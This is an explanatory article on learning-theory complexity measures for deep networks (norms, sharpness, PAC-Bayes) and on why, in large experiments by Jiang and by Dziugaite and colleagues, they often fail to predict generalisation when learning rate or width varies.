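# Why complexity measures of trained neural networks often fail to predict generalisation when learning rate or width varies

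## What a complexity measure is and what it is asked to predict

A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained neural network, and sometimes from its training data, to predict how much worse the network will do on new data than on the data it was trained on. The idea comes from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to a sample also holds for the population the sample came from. Researchers have proposed dozens of such measures for deep networks. When the learning rate or width changes, many of them rise as the gap in performance shrinks or fall as it grows, and researchers still disagree about why.

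A network that classifies images passes the numbers describing an image through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the scores match the correct labels. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, uses a few examples at a time to estimate which change in the weights would lower the loss, and takes a small step in that direction.

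Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the batch size is the number of examples used to compute it. Width is the number of units in each layer (in image networks, the number of filters), and depth is the number of layers.

### The gap and why it is a puzzle

The training error is the share of training examples that the network misclassifies. The test error is the same share for examples not used in training, and it estimates the error on unseen data. The generalisation gap is the error on unseen data minus the training error. A network that gets every training image right and 85% of the test images right has a gap of about 15 percentage points. In the experiments relevant here, training continues until the training error is close to zero, so the gap and the test error are nearly equal.

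Deep networks in practical use are over-parameterised, meaning that they have many more weights than training examples. Conventional wisdom, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) recalls, held that such models should generalise badly. With enough free weights, a network can match any set of labels, so a perfect fit doesn't show that it has found a rule. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues showed that networks do have this capacity. They replaced the labels of a standard image set with random ones, kept the training settings the same, and found that the networks still fitted the training set perfectly. Test accuracy with random labels can be no better than guessing, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts at 10% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.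 Yet the same networks do well on new images when trained on the true labels.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the results on random labels count against the idea that training only ever reaches simple functions, even though the architecture can express almost anything. If training could reach only a simple class of functions, whatever the data, the gap between training and test error would have to be small on random labels too. Test error on random labels is necessarily high, so training error would also have to be high, but it was low. An explanation of generalisation therefore has to look at the particular weights that training reached on the particular data.

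In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained two-layer networks of different widths on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A hidden layer of 32 units was enough to fit the training data, but wider networks made fewer errors on the test data. They concluded that a good complexity measure should be lower for networks trained on true labels than for networks trained on random labels, should fall as widening the network reduces test error, and should distinguish between networks that reach zero training error by different training methods.

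A test set gives an estimate of the generalisation gap but doesn't explain its size. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) places a satisfactory theory somewhere between that estimate, which depends on every detail of the weights and the data, and classical theory, which ignores nearly all of those details. Complexity measures are meant to fall between the two.

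### The main families of measures

In the formulas below, $W_i$ is the matrix of weights in layer $i$, $W_i^0$ is the matrix of their random starting values, $d$ is the number of layers and $m$ is the number of training examples. The formulas mostly follow *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019). Dziugaite and colleagues use closely related versions, dividing by $m$ and taking the square root, so that they can also compare networks trained on different amounts of data.

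The oldest measure is the **parameter count**. For a plain network with $h_i$ units in layer $i$, leaving out constant terms, it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_{i-1}h_i .$$

A network with more weights can fit a wider range of labellings, so the generalisation gap should grow with the number of weights. Classical theory makes this precise through the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For these networks, it grows roughly as depth times the number of weights. But, as described above, the number of weights is the same for true and random labels, and it rises with width while the test error falls.

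Linear classifiers suggested something better. A support vector machine separates two classes with the plane that leaves the widest space on either side, and the guarantee on its error depends on that space, relative to the spread of the data, and on no count of dimensions. For a neural network the corresponding quantity is the margin: the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. A single odd example can ruin the smallest margin in a training set, so Jiang and colleagues take $\gamma$ to be the 10th percentile, and the **inverse margin** is

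$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}.$$

A small margin means that slight changes would flip many predictions, so the generalisation gap should be larger when the margin is smaller. The margin alone is a weak guide, because multiplying the weights by a constant greater than one enlarges it without changing any predictions. Researchers therefore often divide a norm, which measures the size of the weights, by the margin.

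The simplest norm is the **Frobenius norm**, the square root of the sum of squared weights. Its square for the whole network, and the squared **distance from initialisation**, are

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\|W_i\|_F^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\|W_i-W_i^0\|_F^2 .$$

Limiting the norm of a linear model's weights restricts what it can fit, however many weights it has, and theorists applied the same reasoning to neural networks. The argument for measuring distance from the starting weights is that those weights are random and hold no information about the training data, so whatever the network has memorised must lie in the change from them.

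The **product of spectral norms** is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d}\|W_i\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\|W_i\|_2$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch a vector. The unsquared product caps how far the scores can move when the input moves. A network that has memorised arbitrary labels must give very different scores to similar images, and for that it needs steep changes. As Jiang and colleagues recount, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a bound in 2017 that multiplies this product by a further sum over layers, made of ratios between Frobenius and spectral norms. The further terms matter: Neyshabur and colleagues point out that a cap on steepness by itself yields a guarantee that worsens exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

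The **path norm** takes every route from an input to an output, multiplies the squared weights along it, adds up the products and takes the square root:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{\text{paths}}\ \prod_{w\,\in\,\text{path}} w^2}\, .$$

The path norm measures the combined strength of all paths through a network, and bounds on capacity grow with it. It can be computed without listing every path by squaring each weight, passing in an input of ones, summing the outputs and taking the square root. Some rescalings of the weights change the Frobenius norm but leave the path norm unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues tested several norms on a convolutional network trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. Every norm they tried, divided by the margin, was higher after training on random labels than on true ones, although the training error was zero in both cases. This was encouraging, but comparing random labels with true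 ones is a crude test of whether a measure predicts generalisation.

**Sharpness** ignores the size of the weights and looks at the surroundings of the solution. In the version due to Keskar and colleagues, it is approximately the largest rise in the training loss $\hat L$ under a small change $\nu$ to the weights $w$:

$$\max_{|\nu_i|\,\le\,\alpha(|w_i|+1)} \hat L(w+\nu)-\hat L(w),$$

where $\alpha$ limits the size of the change. If the loss shoots up nearby, the good fit rests on a finely tuned setting of the weights, and a different sample of data would probably have upset it. Keskar and colleagues had noticed that training with large batches gave sharper solutions and worse test error. Jiang and colleagues also turn the definition round. They search for the largest random disturbance $\sigma$ that keeps the average training error at or below 10%, and use $1/\sigma^2$ as the measure.

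Sharpness has a scale problem of its own, and in the random-label test it ranked the smaller networks the wrong way round. Neyshabur and colleagues argued that it needs a norm beside it, and a **PAC-Bayes measure** supplies one. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") concerns a network whose weights someone draws at random from a distribution around the trained ones. Its error on unseen data is, with high probability, at most its training error plus a term that grows with the divergence between this distribution and another one fixed before training. If both are bell-shaped with the same spread $\sigma$, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. With the earlier distribution centred on zero, the measure becomes

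$$\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{4\sigma^2}+\log\frac{m}{\delta}+10 ,$$

where $\|w\|_2^2$ is again the sum of squared weights and $\delta$, which Jiang and colleagues set to 0.01, is the chance that the guarantee fails. The 10 covers their search for $\sigma$ among fewer than 20,000 candidates, since the natural logarithm of 20,000 is about 9.9. Centring the earlier distribution on the starting weights instead puts the distance from initialisation in the numerator. Either way, twice the norm costs nothing if the network also tolerates twice the disturbance.

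### A small network worked through

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and the weights

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden units apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For the input (1, 1), the hidden layer gives (3, 3) and the output scores are 6 and 3. If the first class is correct, the margin on this example is 6 − 3 = 3.

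The squared weights add up to 10 in the first layer and 5 in the second, so the Frobenius norm of the whole network is $\sqrt{15}\approx 3.87$.

$W_1$ turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and stretches no vector by more, so its spectral norm is 3. The spectral norm of $W_2$ is 2. Their product, 6, is an upper bound on how much the network can stretch a change in its input. The largest stretch the network actually produces is a factor of about 4.84, because the directions that the two layers stretch most do not line up.

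Four of the eight routes contain a zero weight and contribute nothing to the path norm. The other four contribute $1\cdot4=4$, $4\cdot4=16$, $4\cdot1=4$ and $1\cdot1=1$. These sum to 25, and the path norm is the square root, 5.

Now compare a second network of the same shape, in which both matrices have 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

| Measure | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
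| Parameter count | 8 | 8 |
| Frobenius norm | 3.87 | 4.00 |
| Product of spectral norms | 6 | 4 |
| Path norm | 5 | 5.66 |

Leaving margins aside, the Frobenius norm and the path norm predict a larger gap for the second network, the product of spectral norms predicts a larger gap for the first, and the parameter count predicts no difference. These predictions conflict, and the calculations alone don't show which is correct.

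### Bounds, rankings and penalties

People use these numbers in three ways, and success in one does not carry over to the others.

A *bound* is a theorem. In the form that Jiang and colleagues use, it states that with 99% probability over the draw of the training set,

$$\text{test error}\ \le\ \text{training error}+\sqrt{\mu/m},$$

where $\mu$ is the measure and "test error" means the error on all unseen data. The proof settles that the inequality holds, but the right-hand side may be enormous. Jiang and colleagues derive a parameter-count bound for convolutional networks, with every constant included. For a network of six layers and a million weights, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, it guarantees an error rate of at most about 14 million. Since no error rate exceeds 1, the statement is true and empty. This bound is an extreme case, but most bounds exceed 1 on networks of practical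 size. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, cite four exceptions, beginning with a PAC-Bayes bound that Dziugaite and Roy tightened by numerical optimisation in 2017.

A *ranking* uses the measure only to predict which of two networks has the larger gap, so constants don't matter, and neither does any transformation that preserves order, such as a logarithm or a square root. Dziugaite and colleagues test rankings because, although most bounds are numerically useless, it is still reasonable to check whether they depend on the right things. A valid bound need not rank networks correctly. If the bounds for two networks are 14 million and 20 million, either network can have the larger gap without contradicting the theorem.

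Researchers also tend to drop factors when they turn a bound into a measure, which can reverse the measure's prediction. The capacity bound behind the path norm multiplies each layer's contribution by the number of units in that layer. In the MNIST experiment, the path norm without these factors partly explained why wider networks did better, but Neyshabur and colleagues found that it no longer did once they restored them.

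A *penalty* is a term that training tries to keep small. Weight decay, in its basic form, adds a multiple of the squared Frobenius norm to the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss and, according to Zhang and Louis, typically improves accuracy. A penalty's success or failure does not settle whether the measure explains generalisation. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for caution. The penalty may make the loss harder to minimise, in which case a poor result is weak evidence about the measure. Training also favours some solutions over others, a tendency called implicit bias, which experimenters cannot switch off for a controlled comparison, so a penalty may fail to help because training was already keeping the same quantity small. A penalty also shows only the effect of deliberately reducing a measure, while a ranking has to account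 for differences that arise when someone changes something else.

Changes in learning rate and width are hard tests of how well a measure ranks networks. Changing the learning rate leaves the parameter count the same, so a measure can explain a change in the generalisation gap only through the trained weights. A new width alters the number of weights, so any sum over them gains or loses terms. Jiang and colleagues report that practitioners expect the gap to shrink with a higher learning rate (up to a limit) and with greater width, so a good measure should fall in both cases. In two experiments of about 10,000 networks each, no measure reliably tracked changes in width. The evidence on learning rate is mixed. Several norm-based measures ranked networks backwards in the experiment of Jiang and colleagues, but norm-based measures did better than the others in that of Dziugaite and colleagues.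 The question is why measures with theoretical support so often fail to predict the gap under these two changes, and why two similar experiments disagree about learning rate.

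## What two large experiments found

Before 2019, papers that proposed a complexity measure usually tested it on a few networks, often on toy problems, so it was unclear whether its success would carry over to other settings. Jiang and colleagues trained thousands of networks, systematically varying common hyperparameters, and computed more than 40 measures on them. A year later, Dziugaite and colleagues reused much of this design but changed the scoring, because they thought averages hid the failures a theorist most needs to know about.

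### Seven hyperparameters with three values each

Jiang and colleagues varied seven hyperparameters: learning rate, width, depth, batch size, weight decay, dropout (which switches off a random share of the units at each training step) and the optimiser (the rule that turns an estimated direction of improvement into a change in the weights). Each took three values, giving $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, repeated this five times, and ran it once more on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs cropped to single digits. In total, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

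Each network was a stack of 2, 4 or 8 convolutional blocks, in which small filters slide over the image, with 192, 384 or 768 filters per layer. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, used learning rates of 0.01, 0.032 and 0.1. Adam and RMSProp, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, used 0.0001, 0.00032 and 0.001. The size of the training set stayed the same throughout.

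Jiang and colleagues stopped training when the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, reached 0.01. At that value, a network gives the correct class a probability of about 99% on a typical training image. If every network instead trains for the same number of steps, some fit the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone predicts the generalisation gap quite well. A complexity measure could then succeed just by reflecting how far training had got. The fixed target removes most of this effect but not all of it. The researchers estimated the loss from 100 random batches, so the final values scattered around 0.01, and this scatter had some predictive value.

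For a similar reason, they left out data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training images. Networks trained with augmentation often could not reach the target loss, and they generalise better as a group, so a measure that detected only the use of augmentation would have seemed to predict generalisation.

### Scoring one hyperparameter at a time

The simplest way to score a measure is to take every pair of networks and ask whether the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap. Kendall's rank coefficient does this. For $n$ networks with measure values $\mu_i$ and gaps $g_i$,

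$$\tau=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{sign}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i-g_j).$$

Each pair counts +1 if the two rankings agree on its order and −1 if they disagree. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 if the measure is unrelated to the gap.

Over a mixed pool of networks, a measure can score well on this coefficient just by tracking one hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a measure that identifies a network's depth perfectly and is otherwise random. Because depth had a large effect on the generalisation gap in their experiment, this measure would score 0.362 over the whole pool, close to the path norm's 0.373, despite containing information only about depth.

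The remedy is the granulated Kendall coefficient. To score a measure on learning rate, it groups the networks in threes that differ only in learning rate, with the other six hyperparameters fixed, and computes $\tau$ within each group. In a made-up example, the gaps at the low, middle and high learning rates are 15, 13 and 12 percentage points, and some norm is 40, 55 and 50. From low to middle and from low to high, the gap falls and the norm rises, so each pair counts −1. From middle to high both fall, which counts +1. The group's coefficient is the average of the three, −1/3. There are $3^6 = 729$ such groups, ignoring the few networks that never reached the target loss, and the average over them is the measure's score for learning rate. Averaging the scores for all seven hyperparameters gives the overall coefficient, $\Psi$. For the imaginary depth measure, $\Psi$ drops to 0.11.

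If there are no ties, a measure with a score of $s$ for a single hyperparameter ranks a fraction $(1+s)/2$ of the pairs correctly. A score of 0.7 means 85% are correct, and a score of −0.7 means 15% are correct, which is much worse than guessing.

### Scores for learning rate and width

The table gives scores for six measures on both image sets. Here the spectral bound is the product of spectral norms together with the other terms the theorem requires. The sharpness bound is built like the PAC-Bayes measure but uses the worst-case perturbation of the weights instead of a random one.

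| Measure | Learning rate, CIFAR-10 | Width, CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SVHN | Width, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialisation | −0.718 | −0.166 | −0.627 | −0.030 |
| Spectral bound | −0.665 | −0.240 | −0.469 | −0.110 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.174 | −0.170 | 0.173 | −0.040 |
| Path norm | 0.049 | 0.178 | 0.046 | 0.061 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.716 | 0.185 | 0.633 | 0.192 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.705 | −0.086 | 0.598 | 0.066 |

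When the learning rate changed, the distance from initialisation ranked about 86% of the CIFAR-10 pairs in the wrong order. Training at a higher learning rate moved the weights further from their starting point and usually gave a smaller gap, although the measure is based on the theory that a greater distance goes with more memorisation. Jiang and colleagues suspected weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and so away from their starting values, but the distance still correlated negatively with the gap in networks trained without it. The correlation was also strongly negative when dropout varied, at −0.833. Jiang and colleagues concluded that norms tend to fail when a hyperparameter adds randomness to training.

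Sharpness predicted the effect of learning rate well, and the PAC-Bayes measure's scores show that this success comes from the tolerance to disturbance. The measure scores 0.042 for learning rate with the distance from initialisation in the numerator, 0.705 with the squared size of the weights there instead, and 0.744 with no norm, only the inverse of the tolerated disturbance. Including a norm therefore adds nothing or does harm. The same holds for width, though the differences are much smaller, with scores of −0.142, −0.086 and 0.056 respectively.

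Not every norm failed on learning rate. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms scored 0.538. Another measure divides each layer's squared Frobenius norm by its squared spectral norm and sums the results, which shows roughly how many directions the layers stretch strongly. It scored 0.744, as high as the inverse disturbance, but it scored −0.898 for depth, and its correlation with the gap over the whole pool of networks was almost exactly zero. The path norm's score for learning rate is weak whether it is 0.049 or the 0.216 given in a fuller list in the same paper.

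The width scores are all small. To gauge how hard the task was, Jiang and colleagues included an artificial measure, the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. It scored 0.536 for learning rate and 0.360 for width. Several real measures beat it on learning rate, but none came close on width. The best real measure on width was a version of sharpness that scales the disturbance to the size of each weight. It scored 0.269, which means it ranked about 63% of pairs correctly.

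The two simplest norms also score much like the parameter count when the width changes. The parameter count always rises with width, and it scored −0.171 on CIFAR-10 because wider networks had the smaller gap somewhat more often than not. The Frobenius norm scored −0.170 and the distance from initialisation −0.166. On SVHN the parameter count scored −0.048 and the two norms −0.040 and −0.030. These similar scores would be expected if both norms rose with width almost every time, regardless of how the gap changed.

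A correlation, even a granulated one, doesn't show that a measure explains anything. A higher learning rate might lower both the sharpness and the gap without the sharpness having any influence on the gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a test borrowed from causal inference. It measures how much the direction of change in a measure reveals about the direction of change in the gap, once the values of up to two hyperparameters are known. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each measure is given its lowest score across all choices of the known hyperparameters. The sharpness measure that did best on width also came out ahead here, at 0.054. The spectral bound scored 0.036 and the path norm 0.024. The test ignores whether a relationship is positive or negative, so a measure that consistently falls when the gap rises still counts as informative. The spectral bound does carry information about generalisation,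 but its relationship with the gap is the reverse of what the theorem behind it suggests.

### Average against worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues varied learning rate, width and depth, with five values each, as well as the data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN) and the number of training images (6,250, 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000). They trained a network from ten random seeds for each of the 1,000 resulting settings, where a seed fixes the starting weights and the other random choices in a run. They discarded about 300 of the 10,000 runs, which missed the target loss of 0.01 or a training accuracy of 99%. The networks were of the same general type as before, and the 24 measures were closely related to those of Jiang and colleagues.

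The settings differ in ways that matter for comparing results:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Dziugaite and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates | 0.01 to 0.1 with momentum; 0.0001 to 0.001 with Adam and RMSProp | 0.001 to 0.01, momentum only |
| Filters per layer | 192, 384, 768 | 200, 250, 300, 350, 400 |
| Blocks | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Training images | fixed | 6,250 to 50,000 |
| Dropout and weight decay | varied | none |
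| Score | average over comparisons | worst case over environments |

For the optimiser that both groups used, the highest learning rate in one experiment is the lowest in the other. The widest networks are twice as wide as the narrowest in one experiment and four times as wide in the other.

An environment, in the vocabulary of Dziugaite and colleagues, is a pair of settings that are identical except for one hyperparameter. An example is a network of four blocks and 300 filters trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, at learning rate 0.001 and at learning rate 0.01. With ten seeds on each side there are 100 ways to pair a run from one setting with a run from the other. For each pair the measure predicts which run has the larger gap. The sign-error is the share of wrong predictions,

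$$\mathrm{SE}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,1-\operatorname{sign}(G'-G)\,\operatorname{sign}(C'-C)\,\big],$$

where $G$ and $G'$ are the gaps of the two runs, $C$ and $C'$ are the values of the measure, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over seeds only. A sign-error of 0 means that the measure is right for every pair of seeds, 1 means that it is wrong for every pair, and 0.5 is the level of a coin flip. In practice they gave more weight to pairs with clearly different gaps and dropped those whose difference could be an accident of the test images. The experiment produced 1.6 million pairs in all.

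The mean sign-error over all environments is essentially the granulated coefficient rescaled, since a coefficient of $\Psi$ corresponds to a mean sign-error of $(1-\Psi)/2$. Dziugaite and colleagues instead report the robust sign-error, the largest sign-error in any environment of the family under study. An example with four invented environments shows the difference.

| Environment | Sign-error, measure A | Sign-error, measure B |
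|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 to 0.01, shallow network | 0 | 0.25 |
| Learning rate 0.001 to 0.01, deep network | 0 | 0.25 |
| Width 200 to 400, shallow network | 0 | 0.25 |
| Width 200 to 400, deep network | 1 | 0.25 |
| **Mean** | **0.25** | **0.25** |
| **Worst case** | **1** | **0.25** |

A and B are equally good on average, but A is wrong every time a deep network gets wider, so any theory behind A has the effect of width backwards in deep networks. B's mistakes are scattered. This difference might not matter to someone who wants a rough tool for choosing among networks, but it should matter a good deal to someone testing a theory of generalisation. A's failure is also the more useful discovery, because it shows where to look for the problem.

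Dziugaite and colleagues judge a measure by its worst case because they treat it as the prediction of a theory about a stated range of situations, and they hold that a theory is "as strong as its weakest part". But they don't require a measure to succeed under every conceivable change, and they use support vector machines to explain why that would be too much to ask.

### What a support vector machine shows about causes

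Dziugaite and colleagues consider a simple case in which a plane can classify every training example correctly. A support vector machine describes the plane by a perpendicular vector $w$, and finds the shortest $w$ for which $y\langle w,x\rangle \ge 1$ holds on every training example $x$ with label $y=\pm1$. The length of this $w$ is one divided by the distance from the plane to the nearest example, so it is 2 if that example is half a unit away and 4 if it is a quarter of a unit away. The shortest $w$ therefore gives the plane farthest from its nearest example.

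When the number of training examples $n$ is much larger than the number of input dimensions $p$, classical theory explains why such a classifier does well on new data. Any plane that fits the training data has an error of at most roughly $p/n$, regardless of how the plane was chosen. This bound gets worse with every added dimension, so it can't explain why a classifier would keep working equally well as $p$ grows. A bound based on the margin, which is the clear space between the plane and the nearest training inputs, can still explain it. If a plane with vector $w_*$ really does separate the two classes, and all inputs lie within a distance $\rho$ of the origin, the error has a bound that rises with $\rho\|w_*\|$, falls with $n$ and does not contain $p$.

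Nobody knows $w_*$ in practice, since it describes the true boundary. A third bound replaces it with the length of $w$, the vector the method found. This version uses only measurable quantities, and it may track the error very well from one data set to the next. But dividing $w$ by ten after training cuts the complexity in the formula to a tenth without moving the plane, so every prediction and error stays the same. The length therefore does not cause the errors. It may still track them because $w$ is short when the data leave a wide gap between the classes and the algorithm finds it, and such data are also easy to classify.

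A by-product of this sort can be an excellent predictor as long as the algorithm is the support vector machine, but it stops being one when someone interferes with the relationship that produced it. If researchers accepted only measures that survive every possible intervention, they would in effect be searching for causes, and Dziugaite and colleagues point to results in statistics that link this kind of robustness to causation. Researchers would also have to reject measures like the length of $w$, which work over a wide and useful range of conditions. Dziugaite and colleagues propose choosing in advance which environments a measure should cover and then requiring it to work in all of them. The five hyperparameters of the experiment are one such choice, which doesn't include interfering with the weights.

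The conference reviewers of the paper by Dziugaite and colleagues disagreed about this reasoning. One accepted that worst-case scoring follows from the aim of testing theories by their predictions. Another remained unconvinced after reading the reply and called the justification merely poetic, since nobody had formally shown why the worst case is the better quantity. Another objection was that a maximum depends heavily on which environments are in the set, and that with two widths instead of five the results for width would probably have looked quite different. This last point seems right to me arithmetically, since adding environments can raise a maximum but never lower it.

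 The reverse holds too: a small set of environments can make a measure look robust when it isn't.

One reviewer also thought that the independence test of Jiang and colleagues already did much the same thing, because it takes a minimum over sets of known hyperparameters. Dziugaite and colleagues replied that the test first averages over all values of those hyperparameters, which can hide a failure at one value. The reviewer did not accept that reading of the formula.

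### Results under worst-case scoring

All 24 measures failed, because each predicted the wrong direction for every pair of seeds in at least one environment (a robust sign-error of 1). This was still true on SVHN alone, although many measures then had sign-errors near zero in about 90% of the environments. Rejecting a measure for one total failure among thousands of environments is a strict standard, so the breakdown by hyperparameter is more informative than the overall result.

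Most measures did well when the number of training images changed, which Jiang and colleagues had not tested. Some of that success is automatic, because the measures are divided by training set size. Even one based on a constant, such as the parameter count, falls as the data grow, and the gap generally falls as well. Measures based on the trained weights were less certain to fall, because the weights can grow with more data. In some environments, mostly those with networks of two blocks and 200 filters, the measures built on products of Frobenius norms rose despite the division.

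When depth varied, every measure failed in at least one environment, and many failed in most. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better. One of these, which scales its perturbation to the size of each weight, did well when depth changed from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily. When only SVHN was considered, the path norm made no errors on depth.

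For width, the robust sign-error of every measure was close to 1, partly because changing the width hardly changed the generalisation gap. The averages agree fairly well with those of the earlier experiment. On CIFAR-10, most measures did poorly, but the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measure with scaled perturbations did better.

Dziugaite and colleagues also traced individual failures. On SVHN, the PAC-Bayes measure with the squared weights in its numerator had a sign-error above 0.01 in only 16 of the width environments. All 16 involved two-block networks trained on fewer than 50,000 images at one of the three highest learning rates. The measure's ten failures on depth occurred with the widest networks, the two lowest learning rates and the smallest training set. Whether the measure correctly predicts the effect of changing one hyperparameter thus depends on the values of the others, which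 a single average for width or depth would not show.

They then checked directly how much averaging hides by pooling all environments that shared the same change, such as every move from two blocks to three, whatever the other settings. With the same networks and measures, pooling lowered the worst sign-error of some measures, among them the path norm divided by the margin, to far below 1.

On learning rate, Dziugaite and colleagues report that norm-based measures did better than the others, the opposite of how the distance from initialisation and the spectral bound performed in the earlier experiment. The evidence for this is thinner than for their other findings. They state it in one sentence of the introduction, without giving figures or naming the measures, and their discussion of the results covers training set size, depth and width. The norm-based measures could also have done better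 than the rest and still failed badly in some environments. It matters which norms produced the result, because Jiang and colleagues' scores for norms ranged from −0.722 for the product of spectral norms to 0.744 for the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norms. The data needed to settle this are public in *robust generalization measures*, an online code repository by Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, which includes a file with the settings, measures and generalisation error of their runs.

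In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of score. They trained three types of image network on CIFAR-10, used the granulated coefficient to find promising measures, and then looked at the spread of sign-errors for each hyperparameter. For networks of the type used in the two earlier experiments, many measures had a mean sign-error near or above 0.5 when the learning rate changed, while a broader set did well when the weight decay changed. A measure with a good average score could therefore still do poorly when the learning rate changed. Their result does not decide between the earlier experiments, because they measured the gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on artificially degraded test images, and because they trained every network for 100 passes through the data instead of to a fixed loss.

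## First explanation: weight norms change when the network's function does not

A network's classifications depend only on the scores it outputs, and many different weight settings produce exactly the same scores. Most complexity measures, however, depend on the weights themselves. Zhang and Louis hypothesise that measures computed from trained weights do badly because they "measure the wrong object". Generalisation, they argue, is a property of the function the network computes, while a particular set of weights also reflects the details of training. They claim more firmly that most of these measures are fragile, meaning that a small change in training that hardly affects the test error can change a measure's size by orders of magnitude or reverse its trend.

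### One function, many weight settings

The simplest example needs no training. Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by 10 multiplies its output by 10. So if we multiply the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next layer by 10, the two factors cancel and the network gives the same scores as before for every input. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025), which examines whether such rescaling can improve PAC-Bayes guarantees, gives the general version. Each hidden unit can have its own positive factor, which multiplies its incoming weights and divides its outgoing ones.

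Suppose both layers start with a Frobenius norm of 1 and a spectral norm of 1, and the rescaling multiplies the first layer by 10 and the second by 0.1. The sum of squared weights rises from 1 + 1 = 2 to 100 + 0.01 = 100.01. The product of spectral norms stays at 1, since 10 × 0.1 = 1. The path norm is also unchanged, because the second layer cancels the factor of 10² that each path gains from the first. A measure built on the sum of squares therefore predicts a much larger generalisation gap for the rescaled network, although both networks have the same gap.

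The PAC-Bayes measure has the same problem. It does not change if a network with twice the norm also tolerates weight noise with twice the standard deviation, but rescaling two layers in opposite directions reduces the noise the network tolerates. The first layer's outputs are now ten times as large, so noise in the second layer's weights disturbs the scores ten times as much, while noise in the first layer's weights disturbs them a tenth as much. If the two layers' noise contributed equally before, the network now tolerates a noise variance $\sigma^2$ only about a fiftieth as large. The squared norm is about 50 times as large, so the main term, $\|w\|_2^2/4\sigma^2$, grows about 2,500-fold, although the network computes the same function.

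According to *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026), gradient methods do not single out one of the equivalent weight settings. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that rescaling a ReLU network leaves its function unchanged but changes the course of gradient descent. In the example, rescaling makes the first layer's gradient a tenth as large and the second layer's ten times as large, so one further training step would take the two networks to different functions. The final norms therefore depend on the starting weights, the optimiser and the learning rate, as well as on the function the network learns.

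### Why a higher learning rate lengthens the weights

Normalisation layers, which most modern networks contain, provide another way to change weight norms without changing the network's function. Batch normalisation takes the input to each unit, subtracts its mean over the current batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. Tripling all the weights that feed the unit triples the input, its mean and its standard deviation, so the normalised value stays the same. If every trained layer is followed by such a step, the whole network is scale invariant, meaning that the weights $c\theta$ compute the same function as $\theta$ for any positive number $c$.

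Moving the weights straight outwards from zero then leaves the loss $L$ unchanged, so its slope in that direction is zero. The gradient $\nabla L$ must therefore be perpendicular to the weights. A plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $\theta$ by $\theta-\eta\nabla L$, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the new length:

$$\|\theta-\eta\nabla L\|^2=\|\theta\|^2+\eta^2\|\nabla L\|^2 .$$

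Every gradient step perpendicular to the weights lengthens them. For example, the weights (3, 4) have squared length 25. If the gradient is (−8, 6), a step with learning rate 0.01 raises the squared length to 25.01, and a step with learning rate 0.1 raises it to 26.

The growth slows over time because, in a scale-invariant network, making the weights $c$ times longer makes the gradient $c$ times smaller. If $G$ is the length of the gradient at weights of length 1, each step adds $\eta^2G^2/\|\theta\|^2$ to the squared length. If $G$ stayed constant, the squared length after a large number of steps $t$ would be about $\eta G\sqrt{2t}$, so a learning rate ten times higher would give a squared norm ten times larger. In real training, $G$ changes, weight decay shrinks the weights, and a run with a higher learning rate may need fewer steps to reach its target loss. The derivation still gives a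 reason for norms to rise with the learning rate. Since a higher rate usually shrinks the generalisation gap, norms would have to fall for a norm-based measure to predict this correctly.

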